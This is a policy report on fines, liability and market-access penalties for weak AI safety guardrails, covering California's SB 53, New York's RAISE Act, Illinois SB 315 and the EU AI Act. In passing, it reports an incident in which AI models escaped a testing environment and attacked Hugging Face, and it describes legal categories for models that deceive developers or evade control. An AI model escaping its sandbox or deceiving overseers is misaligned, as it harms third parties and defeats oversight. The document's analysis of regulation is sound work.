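# Laws that make AI developers pay for weak safety guardrails: fines, liability and loss of market access

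## How a penalty is meant to change what a developer spends on safety

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that lowers the chance of an AI system causing harm. In refusal training, a common guardrail, the developer (the company that builds the model) trains it on examples of requests it should turn down, such as requests for help making a weapon. A company that runs a public chatbot can also check its users' ages and keep children out of some conversations. Other guardrails protect people before a model has any users. For example, engineers who test whether a model can break into computer systems can run it on machines with no internet connection, so that its attacks never reach a real target.

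These safeguards cost money and often have other drawbacks. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that refusal training can leave a model turning down plainly safe questions that merely touch on a sensitive topic. Age checks lose some adult customers who do not want to show identification, and isolation makes testing slower and less realistic. So a developer has to decide how much to spend on safety. Governments and campaigners who think developers spend too little have proposed to change that decision by making weak safeguards expensive. Legislators in US states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to catastrophic risk, though only some of these concern safeguards.

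### Why a developer may spend too little

A firm's incentive to be careful without a law is usually explained by who bears the harm and what they know about the risk. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, works through several cases that carry over to AI. If the people at risk are a firm's own customers, and they can see how risky each firm's product is, the firm needs no law to make it careful, because customers add the expected harm to the price and buy elsewhere when the total is too high. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and in the model no firm takes any. If the victims are strangers to the firm, its sales do not depend on their safety. A hospital may be able to test a model before buying it, but a teenager talking to a chatbot mostly cannot, and someone who loses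 their savings to a fraudster using an AI voice-cloning tool never bought anything from the developer.

Selling to other businesses can also weaken a developer's incentive to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing deployers, the businesses that build the model into their own products. The developer's safety training benefits all of them, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as toxic or unqualified answers, not catastrophes.

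Safety research also takes computing time on the same chips that serve customers and train the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from an illustrative laboratory that gives 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. Each additional percentage point for safety reduces current or future sales.

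Competition further increases what a developer loses by delaying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing toward AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a commercial prize for arriving early and the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The racers finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule chosen for their joint benefit would spread the same progress over 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The more useful result for designing a penalty is that a laboratory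 that slows down alone risks its lead and gains much less safety than a rule for everyone would provide, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

In the industry's latest response to this problem, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in late September 2026 to voluntary safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast developers can move. Gan finds that audits of this kind can still lower risk by raising safety effort, but a laboratory gains as much as before from going faster.

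Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds reasons why companies in a young industry may spend too little on safety. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals share its benefits. An accident at one company would hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the company at fault would bear only part of that damage. Founders of venture-backed firms also tend to be overconfident. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and argues for compulsory insurance, but these mechanisms are standard economics.

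### What a law can require, and how it can make failure costly

A law meant to close the gap can require a developer to spend a set amount, follow a process, or reach a result.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They estimated that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety at the time. Theirs is the best-known call for a set level of safety spending, but it was never a law. The same year, OpenAI made a narrower promise to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on aligning superintelligent AI.

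A rule that developers spend a set share on safety is hard to enforce. Outsiders can measure computing power, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users with it. Telling safety research from capability research is harder because, as Gan notes in the paper on allocating computing power, genuine safety work sometimes makes models more capable too. Safety spending is also only a rough measure of how much danger is avoided. In the racing model, requiring every laboratory to give a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to only about 54 percent.

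Enacted AI statutes mostly require companies to follow procedures: assess the risks, write down how they will handle them, test, and report. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, through risk management programs and impact assessments. Curl and Rozenshtein noted in March 2026 that its provisions would not apply until June 2026 at the earliest. The statutes on severe risks are similar and apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Each law sets its own definition of a frontier developer, usually based on the computing power used in training and annual revenue. The central document is the safety framework, in which the developer states how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

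A duty of result requires a developer to achieve a set outcome but lets it choose the method. The AI Futures Project has described a regime in which independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's models and the government caps it. A regulator cannot enforce such a cap unless someone can estimate the risk, and Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for frontier models an open challenge. It is easier to check whether a company has followed a required process, but a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

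Laws can give a developer a reason to meet such duties in four ways. A civil penalty is money the developer pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. Damages go to the person harmed, and a court bases the amount on the loss and sometimes raises it to punish the developer. Loss of market access reduces the developer's sales, as when a regulator orders a model off the market or a government stops buying it. A safe harbor rewards a developer that meets stated conditions by protecting it from some liability, so a company with weak safeguards forfeits a protection its rivals have.

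Civil penalties and damages also differ in who has to act. A private right of action lets the people harmed sue without waiting for an official. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain that victims who know who injured them bring useful information to court, but that public enforcement may work better when victims cannot identify the injurer. A family with a record of a relative's conversations knows which chatbot to blame, whereas the customers of a bank that hackers robbed may never learn which model, if any, the hackers used. Damages are also available only after the harm, and they cannot undo harm that is irreversible. An official can penalize a missing safeguard before anything has gone wrong.

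### The arithmetic of deterrence

Let C be everything a safeguard costs the developer, including lost sales. Let F be the penalty for doing without it, and p the chance of actually having to pay. The expected penalty is p times F. In Polinsky and Shavell's account, a party breaks a rule if its gain from doing so exceeds the expected penalty, and the gain may simply be the money it saves on a precaution. Leaving out the safeguard therefore pays unless

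p × F > C, or, put the other way round, F > C / p.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue is weighing a $100 million safeguard that would cut its chance of a penalty from 10 percent to zero. The break-even penalty is $100 million divided by 0.1, which is $1 billion, or 5 percent of annual revenue. A $50 million fine would have an expected cost of $5 million, a twentieth of the cost of the safeguard.

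The result is very sensitive to p:

| Chance of having to pay | Break-even penalty | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | 50% |
| 5% | $2 billion | 10% |
| 10% | $1 billion | 5% |
| 25% | $400 million | 2% |
| 50% | $200 million | 1% |

A safeguard seldom removes all risk of a penalty. If this one lowered the chance from 10 percent to 4 percent, the break-even penalty would rise to about $1.7 billion, because the safeguard would reduce the risk by only 6 percentage points.

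The smallest penalty that gets the safeguard built is C / p, but it isn't always the right penalty, because some safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent. Economists usually recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by p. The formula goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and its modern influence owes most to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. If going without the safeguard causes $300 million of harm on average and p is 10 percent, the fine should be $3 billion. The developer then expects to pay $300 million, the same amount that other people lose on average. It will buy a safeguard that costs $100 million and decline one that costs $400 million, and on this theory both decisions are correct.

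Division by p also explains why damages equal to the loss can be too low. Suppose a missing safeguard causes four users $1 million of harm each, and only one of them can prove the cause. Ordinary damages cost the developer $1 million for $4 million of harm. Multiplying the award by 1/p, here four, makes the developer pay the full $4 million. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) likewise conclude in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

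*Deterrence and Damages* examines a problem with the multiplier. A developer that behaves better usually also becomes less likely to be punished, so a court that calculates 1/p separately for each defendant applies a larger multiplier to the more careful one. Suppose two developers' failings cause equal harm, but the careful developer has a 5 percent chance of having to pay and the careless one has a 20 percent chance. Multipliers of 20 and 5 would give them the same expected penalty. With one average multiplier for both, the careless developer would expect to pay four times as much as the careful one.

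Since only the product of p and F matters, rare, very large fines should deter as well as frequent, moderate ones. Becker's argument favors rare, very large fines because a fine only transfers money, while catching offenders uses up resources. Polinsky and Shavell show that, for parties indifferent to risk, this argument implies setting the fine at the most the offender can pay. They also caution that juries may convict less readily when the sanction is very high, and that offenders may work harder to avoid detection, so that raising F lowers p.

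Curl and Rozenshtein go further and argue that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so regulators may gain more from better monitoring of AI companies than from higher statutory penalties. They rely on a 2013 review of research on deterring crime by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, and it is not obvious that companies with legal departments respond to the odds of punishment the way individual offenders do. The table supports the same policy more directly. Raising the chance of having to pay from 1 percent to 50 percent lowers the break-even penalty from half a year's revenue, which is more than a legislature is likely to write into a statute, to 1 percent of a year's revenue.

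### Negligence and strict liability

In a suit for damages, the court first decides whether the developer owes anything. Under negligence, a defendant pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from a case about a shipping accident. In January 1944, men from a tug readjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* at a Manhattan pier. The barge broke adrift, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

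In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, federal appeals judge Hand (1947) wrote that a barge's owner is liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the resulting loss (L). Hand did not assign numbers to these. He found it fair to expect an attendant on the barge during working hours because the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

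For the developer in the example, B is $100 million. If leaving out the safeguard adds a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion harm, P times L is $200 million and leaving it out is negligent. If the added chance is half a percent, P times L is $50 million, and the developer can leave out the safeguard and owe nothing even if the harm occurs. P is the chance of the harm and differs from p, the chance of having to pay. A court would have to estimate P for a kind of accident that may have no precedent.

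Strict liability makes that estimate unnecessary, because the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Courts reserve the rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In Shavell's basic model, strict liability and negligence produce the same amount of care. A strictly liable developer pays for its safeguards and for whatever harm remains, so it keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. If a court sets the negligence standard at that point, a developer has reason to go just as far, because it owes for the harm if it falls short and gains nothing by doing more.

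Strict liability and negligence affect developers differently when the court knows less than the developer, or when the developer chooses how much to sell. Negligence covers only the precautions that a court can observe and judge, which leaves out, for instance, how hard engineers looked for failures that they never wrote down. It also leaves victims to bear the harm that remains after reasonable care. Suppose the developer installs its safeguard and the product still causes $50 million of expected harm a year. The product's price would include that sum under strict liability but not under negligence, so under negligence the product sells for less than its full cost and the developer sells too much of it. Neither rule is clearly cheaper to run, because strict liability brings more claims and negligence makes each claim more expensive to try.

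Bengio and colleagues lean toward fault-based liability and would hold frontier developers accountable for harms that a developer can reasonably foresee and prevent. They interpret this broadly, counting harms that foreseeably follow from deploying a powerful system whose behavior its maker cannot predict. Product liability law has its own test, the design defect, which the injured person often shows by pointing to a safer design the maker could reasonably have used.

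### What the arithmetic leaves out

A developer that goes without a safeguard risks other losses besides a penalty. Customers may leave after a public failure, and employees may protest or resign. A model under test may also damage the company's own systems. In Gan's racing model, the catastrophe destroys everything, including the laboratories' own stakes. If the expected value of such losses is $60 million in the running example, the expected penalty has to cover only the remaining $40 million, and the break-even penalty falls from $1 billion to $400 million.

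By contrast, underestimating the developer's costs makes the break-even penalty look too low. If the $100 million estimate left out another $150 million in sales lost to rivals during the delay, the true cost is $250 million and the break-even penalty rises to $2.5 billion. The developer loses fewer sales if the rule binds every competitor, because its rivals have to wait too. Effective penalties also have drawbacks. In Tsoy's model, a strict minimum level of safety raises investment but cuts profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market.

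The calculation also assumes that managers know p and weigh it rationally, but an overconfident founder will underestimate it. A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes has no reason to worry about the part it can't pay for. Some companies also treat fines as a business expense and carry on as before.

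## California, New York and Illinois: fines for breaking a published safety plan

Three US states have enacted laws on severe risks from the most capable models. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that doesn't comply. California's law came first, a year after its governor vetoed a much stricter bill.

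### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's rejected *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have made the negligence standard a duty that applied before any accident. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it for models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million.

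*SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), a legislative analysis of the bill that replaced the earlier one, lists some of the earlier bill's more specific duties. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down. It would then have had to assess the model, make reasonable efforts to install safeguards and hire an outside auditor. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

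If a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the state could have sought fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. The maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million minimum, and $100 million and $300 million for one that cost $1 billion to train. The attorney general could also have asked a court for punitive damages or an order to stop.

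Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that rules that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to large models even for basic, low-risk uses, and he wanted the rules to rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do. His veto message called for "severe consequences for bad actors," so he was not objecting to heavy penalties.

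Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report covered disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that new state bills on frontier AI also put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and only they can be fined under the act's penalty clause.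 Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

Estimates of how many companies the law covers differ. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, counts two, OpenAI and xAI. It relies on public estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above the threshold. Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power was used to train a model because developers seldom publish it. The law doesn't cover a very capable model trained with less computing power, and Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

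The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies once a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). With each new model, the developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally.

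All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature defined narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

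A large frontier developer can be fined for four things:

- failing to publish or send in a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- failing to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

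The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under this clause. Duties under other laws still apply, and California used older law when it sued OpenAI over its security practices in November 2026 (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

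Under SB 53, the developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it for departing from that plan. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so California doesn't have to write technical rules for models that may be out of date within months. The law also makes binding some commitments that developers could previously abandon quietly. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason. In its letter to the legislature, it warned that without such a law, competition could increasingly push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it.

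A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that passes a named test of biological weapons knowledge until outside experts have tried and failed to get around its safeguards. Another writes that it assesses biological risks and applies appropriate mitigations. If both release such a model without outside testing, only the first has clearly broken its plan. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that a company could even announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and still comply.

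There are some limits on how vague a plan can be. It has to address all ten subjects, and a developer that describes safeguards it doesn't have risks a fine for a misleading statement. Journalists and business customers can also compare one company's plan with another's. The $1 million ceiling favors precision too, because a fine that small won't deter a company with billions in revenue from making precise promises. A written promise may matter more in a lawsuit for damages, where an injured person could use it to show what the developer considered reasonable.

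A developer can also change its plan. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification. So a developer that has promised a safeguard and then finds it will cost $100 million can build it, break the promise and risk a fine, or amend the plan and owe nothing. Because the developer can amend the plan, even a $1 billion fine might not get the safeguard built. A higher fine would make developers follow their current plans more carefully, but only a minimum standard would stop them from weakening those plans.

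New York's legislature passed a minimum standard in June 2025. That version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The version that became law is closer to California's.

### How the fines shrank

In both states, the penalties fell by at least 90% between an earlier version of the bill and the final one. California legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation in early September 2025, days before the final votes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments were a response to opponents' concerns. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power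 to adjust which developers the law covers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's legislature had set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million. The final text also adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and dropped mandatory outside evaluation. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

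The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called even a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a fine.

The table applies each ceiling to the developer from the earlier example, which has $20 billion in annual revenue and is deciding whether to spend $100 million on a safeguard. It assumes a 10 percent chance of having to pay and, for SB 1047, a model that cost $1 billion to train.

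| Law | Highest fine per violation | Expected penalty | Violations needed to equal the cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first offense (vetoed) | $100 million | $10 million | 10 |
| SB 1047, repeat offense (vetoed) | $300 million | $30 million | about 3 |
| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million | $1 million | 100 |
| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| RAISE Act as first passed, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | 100 |
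| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | $3 million | about 33 |
| RAISE Act, final version, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| RAISE Act, final version, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 | about 333 |

For a single violation, none of these fines is large enough to justify the cost of the safeguard. SB 1047 comes closest, and its fine for a repeat offense would have justified the cost if the developer had more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. Under SB 53, even a developer certain to pay the maximum for one violation would lose only $1 million, which is 1% of the safeguard's cost and about 26 minutes of the developer's revenue.

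SB 53's $1 million maximum fine makes more sense for duties that are cheaper to meet. Suppose a risk assessment costs $200,000 to prepare for publication, and leaving it out would be obvious enough to carry a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine. The expected penalty is $500,000, so publishing is cheaper. SB 53 can plausibly get documents published, but its fines are too small to give developers a financial reason to do expensive engineering or delay a release.

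### Illinois and the outside audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It resembles California's law in most respects, including the deadlines for reporting incidents, which are 15 days ordinarily and 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The main difference is that Illinois requires developers to have an outside party audit them every year. According to CSIS, California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill with the same requirement is still at an early stage.

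Audits address a weakness that ARI found in SB 53. California has no routine way to check whether a developer is following its plan, so the attorney general depends on press reports, tips from employees and suspicion. Anyone can notice when a developer fails to publish a report, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether engineers ran a promised test properly or whether managers ignored the result.

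An audit raises the chance that a developer will have to pay a fine. If it raised that chance from 5 percent to 50 percent, the expected penalty under a $1 million ceiling like California's would grow from $50,000 to $500,000, which is still only half a percent of the cost of the safeguard in the example. And if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own plan, a vague plan will still pass. Even without a fine, an audit can do some good, because managers may fix a problem once somebody independent has written it down.

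### The first year of enforcement

The best-documented dispute over SB 53 concerns a specific promise in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the safety plan required by the law, which OpenAI published in May 2026. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier required particular safeguards.

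In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026) describes the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI assigned no tiers in its reports for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. It assessed the later models under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and placed Astra in the framework's highest category for cyberattack risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control.

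OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulatory requirements. That reply doesn't explain why the tiers were missing. A court might still accept that OpenAI did most of the promised work under another name, and treat the omission as minor when setting the fine.

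SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the most OpenAI could owe depends on the court's method. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, the maximum would be $12 million for twelve violations.

The case is mixed evidence on whether the law leads companies to make vague promises. OpenAI wrote a precise plan, so the law did not keep it from being specific. That may be partly because of rules outside California, since harmful manipulation is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks but is in the European Union's code for general-purpose models. But the precision gave the Midas Project something to check. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the complaint would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had promised only to evaluate its models appropriately.

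SB 53 faced a second test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident to be below the law's reporting threshold.

The definition of a critical safety incident makes that view understandable. Three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, so the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion apply. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially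 raised catastrophic risk. A model that escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers can fall outside all four.

Legislators created part of this gap themselves with the September 2025 amendments, which limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. Under these definitions, a developer can keep many near misses to itself, although a near miss is often the least harmful warning a regulator can get. Wiener has said that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

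OpenAI, which had opposed the law, responded in August by asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on wider incident reporting, compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies and emergency shutdown (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). By early December, a new California bill, the Assure Act, covered some of these subjects. It would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

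No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project's complaint is an accusation from a private group, and only the attorney general can take it to court. One year without a fine is weak evidence about whether the law deters violations, because it could mean that developers mostly comply or that the state has not looked hard for violations.

Two reports from late 2026 judge the law more by the disclosure it requires than by its penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers are still unsure what to require. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. One of its thirteen authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped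 lead the expert group whose advice SB 53 follows and has since joined Anthropic. The report's support for the law's basic design is therefore unsurprising, and its criticisms about verification are more informative.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, similarly argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good reason not to write a particular safety test into a statute, but a weaker reason to keep fines low, since a legislature can raise the fine for breaking a safety plan without deciding what the plan should contain.

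### Federal preemption

Federal law could override the three laws before anyone learns whether they work. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute preempting the three laws.

In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has fought each of these moves, says no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband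 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). An executive order doesn't by itself cancel a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in which federal law would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft covers state laws on AI development, which include SB 53 and similar laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override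 so many state laws.

The November 2026 midterm elections have not settled the matter. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is now possible. If Congress copies SB 53, developers in every state would face the same rules, but the rules would be harder to fix. California can amend its law in the next legislative session and is already considering doing so. ARI points out that updating a federal statute can take years even when most people agree it needs changing.

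## The European Union's AI Act: fines tied to turnover and removal from the market

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, lets the European Commission (the EU's executive body) fine an AI developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For the developer in the running example, with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also ask a developer to take a model off the European market. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, and by early December it had not announced a fine under them.

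People harmed by a model have to seek damages under other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

### What the Act requires

The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. Its strictest rules for developers cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it covers more models and some smaller companies.

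*Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of the Act, gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
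- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

These risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Act has no equivalent of California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

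The duty to mitigate also goes further than SB 53, because a developer has to reduce systemic risks whatever it has committed to in its own safety framework. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain or which safeguards are enough, and most of that detail is in a voluntary code.

### What a developer gains by signing the code of practice

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

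Signing the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not protect a developer from fines. Article 55 lets developers rely on the code until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A developer that follows such a standard will be legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but following the code brings no such presumption. A developer that uses neither, such as Meta, has the same duties as a signatory such as OpenAI but must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

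The code also applies well before a model's release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quotes a measure that lets signatories continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories choose their own criteria for what is acceptable, so a developer still has some reason to keep its promises vague, as in California, but European officials, unlike California's, can test the model themselves.

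### The Commission's powers, from questions to fines

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act set out the Commission's powers. The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents and information from the developer. The formal request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

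The AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other means, including source code. Draft procedural rules would extend inspections to the model's weights and its hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

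The Commission can then request changes, including mitigation if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. If the developer offers its own safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Like SB 53, this holds companies to their promises, but the Commission can reject a promise it finds too weak, and the developer can't later amend it alone.

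The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that "in extreme cases" the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are the most it can impose. The disagreement stems from the wording of Article 93, which allows the Commission to "request" a withdrawal, and Article 101 makes refusal punishable by a fine.

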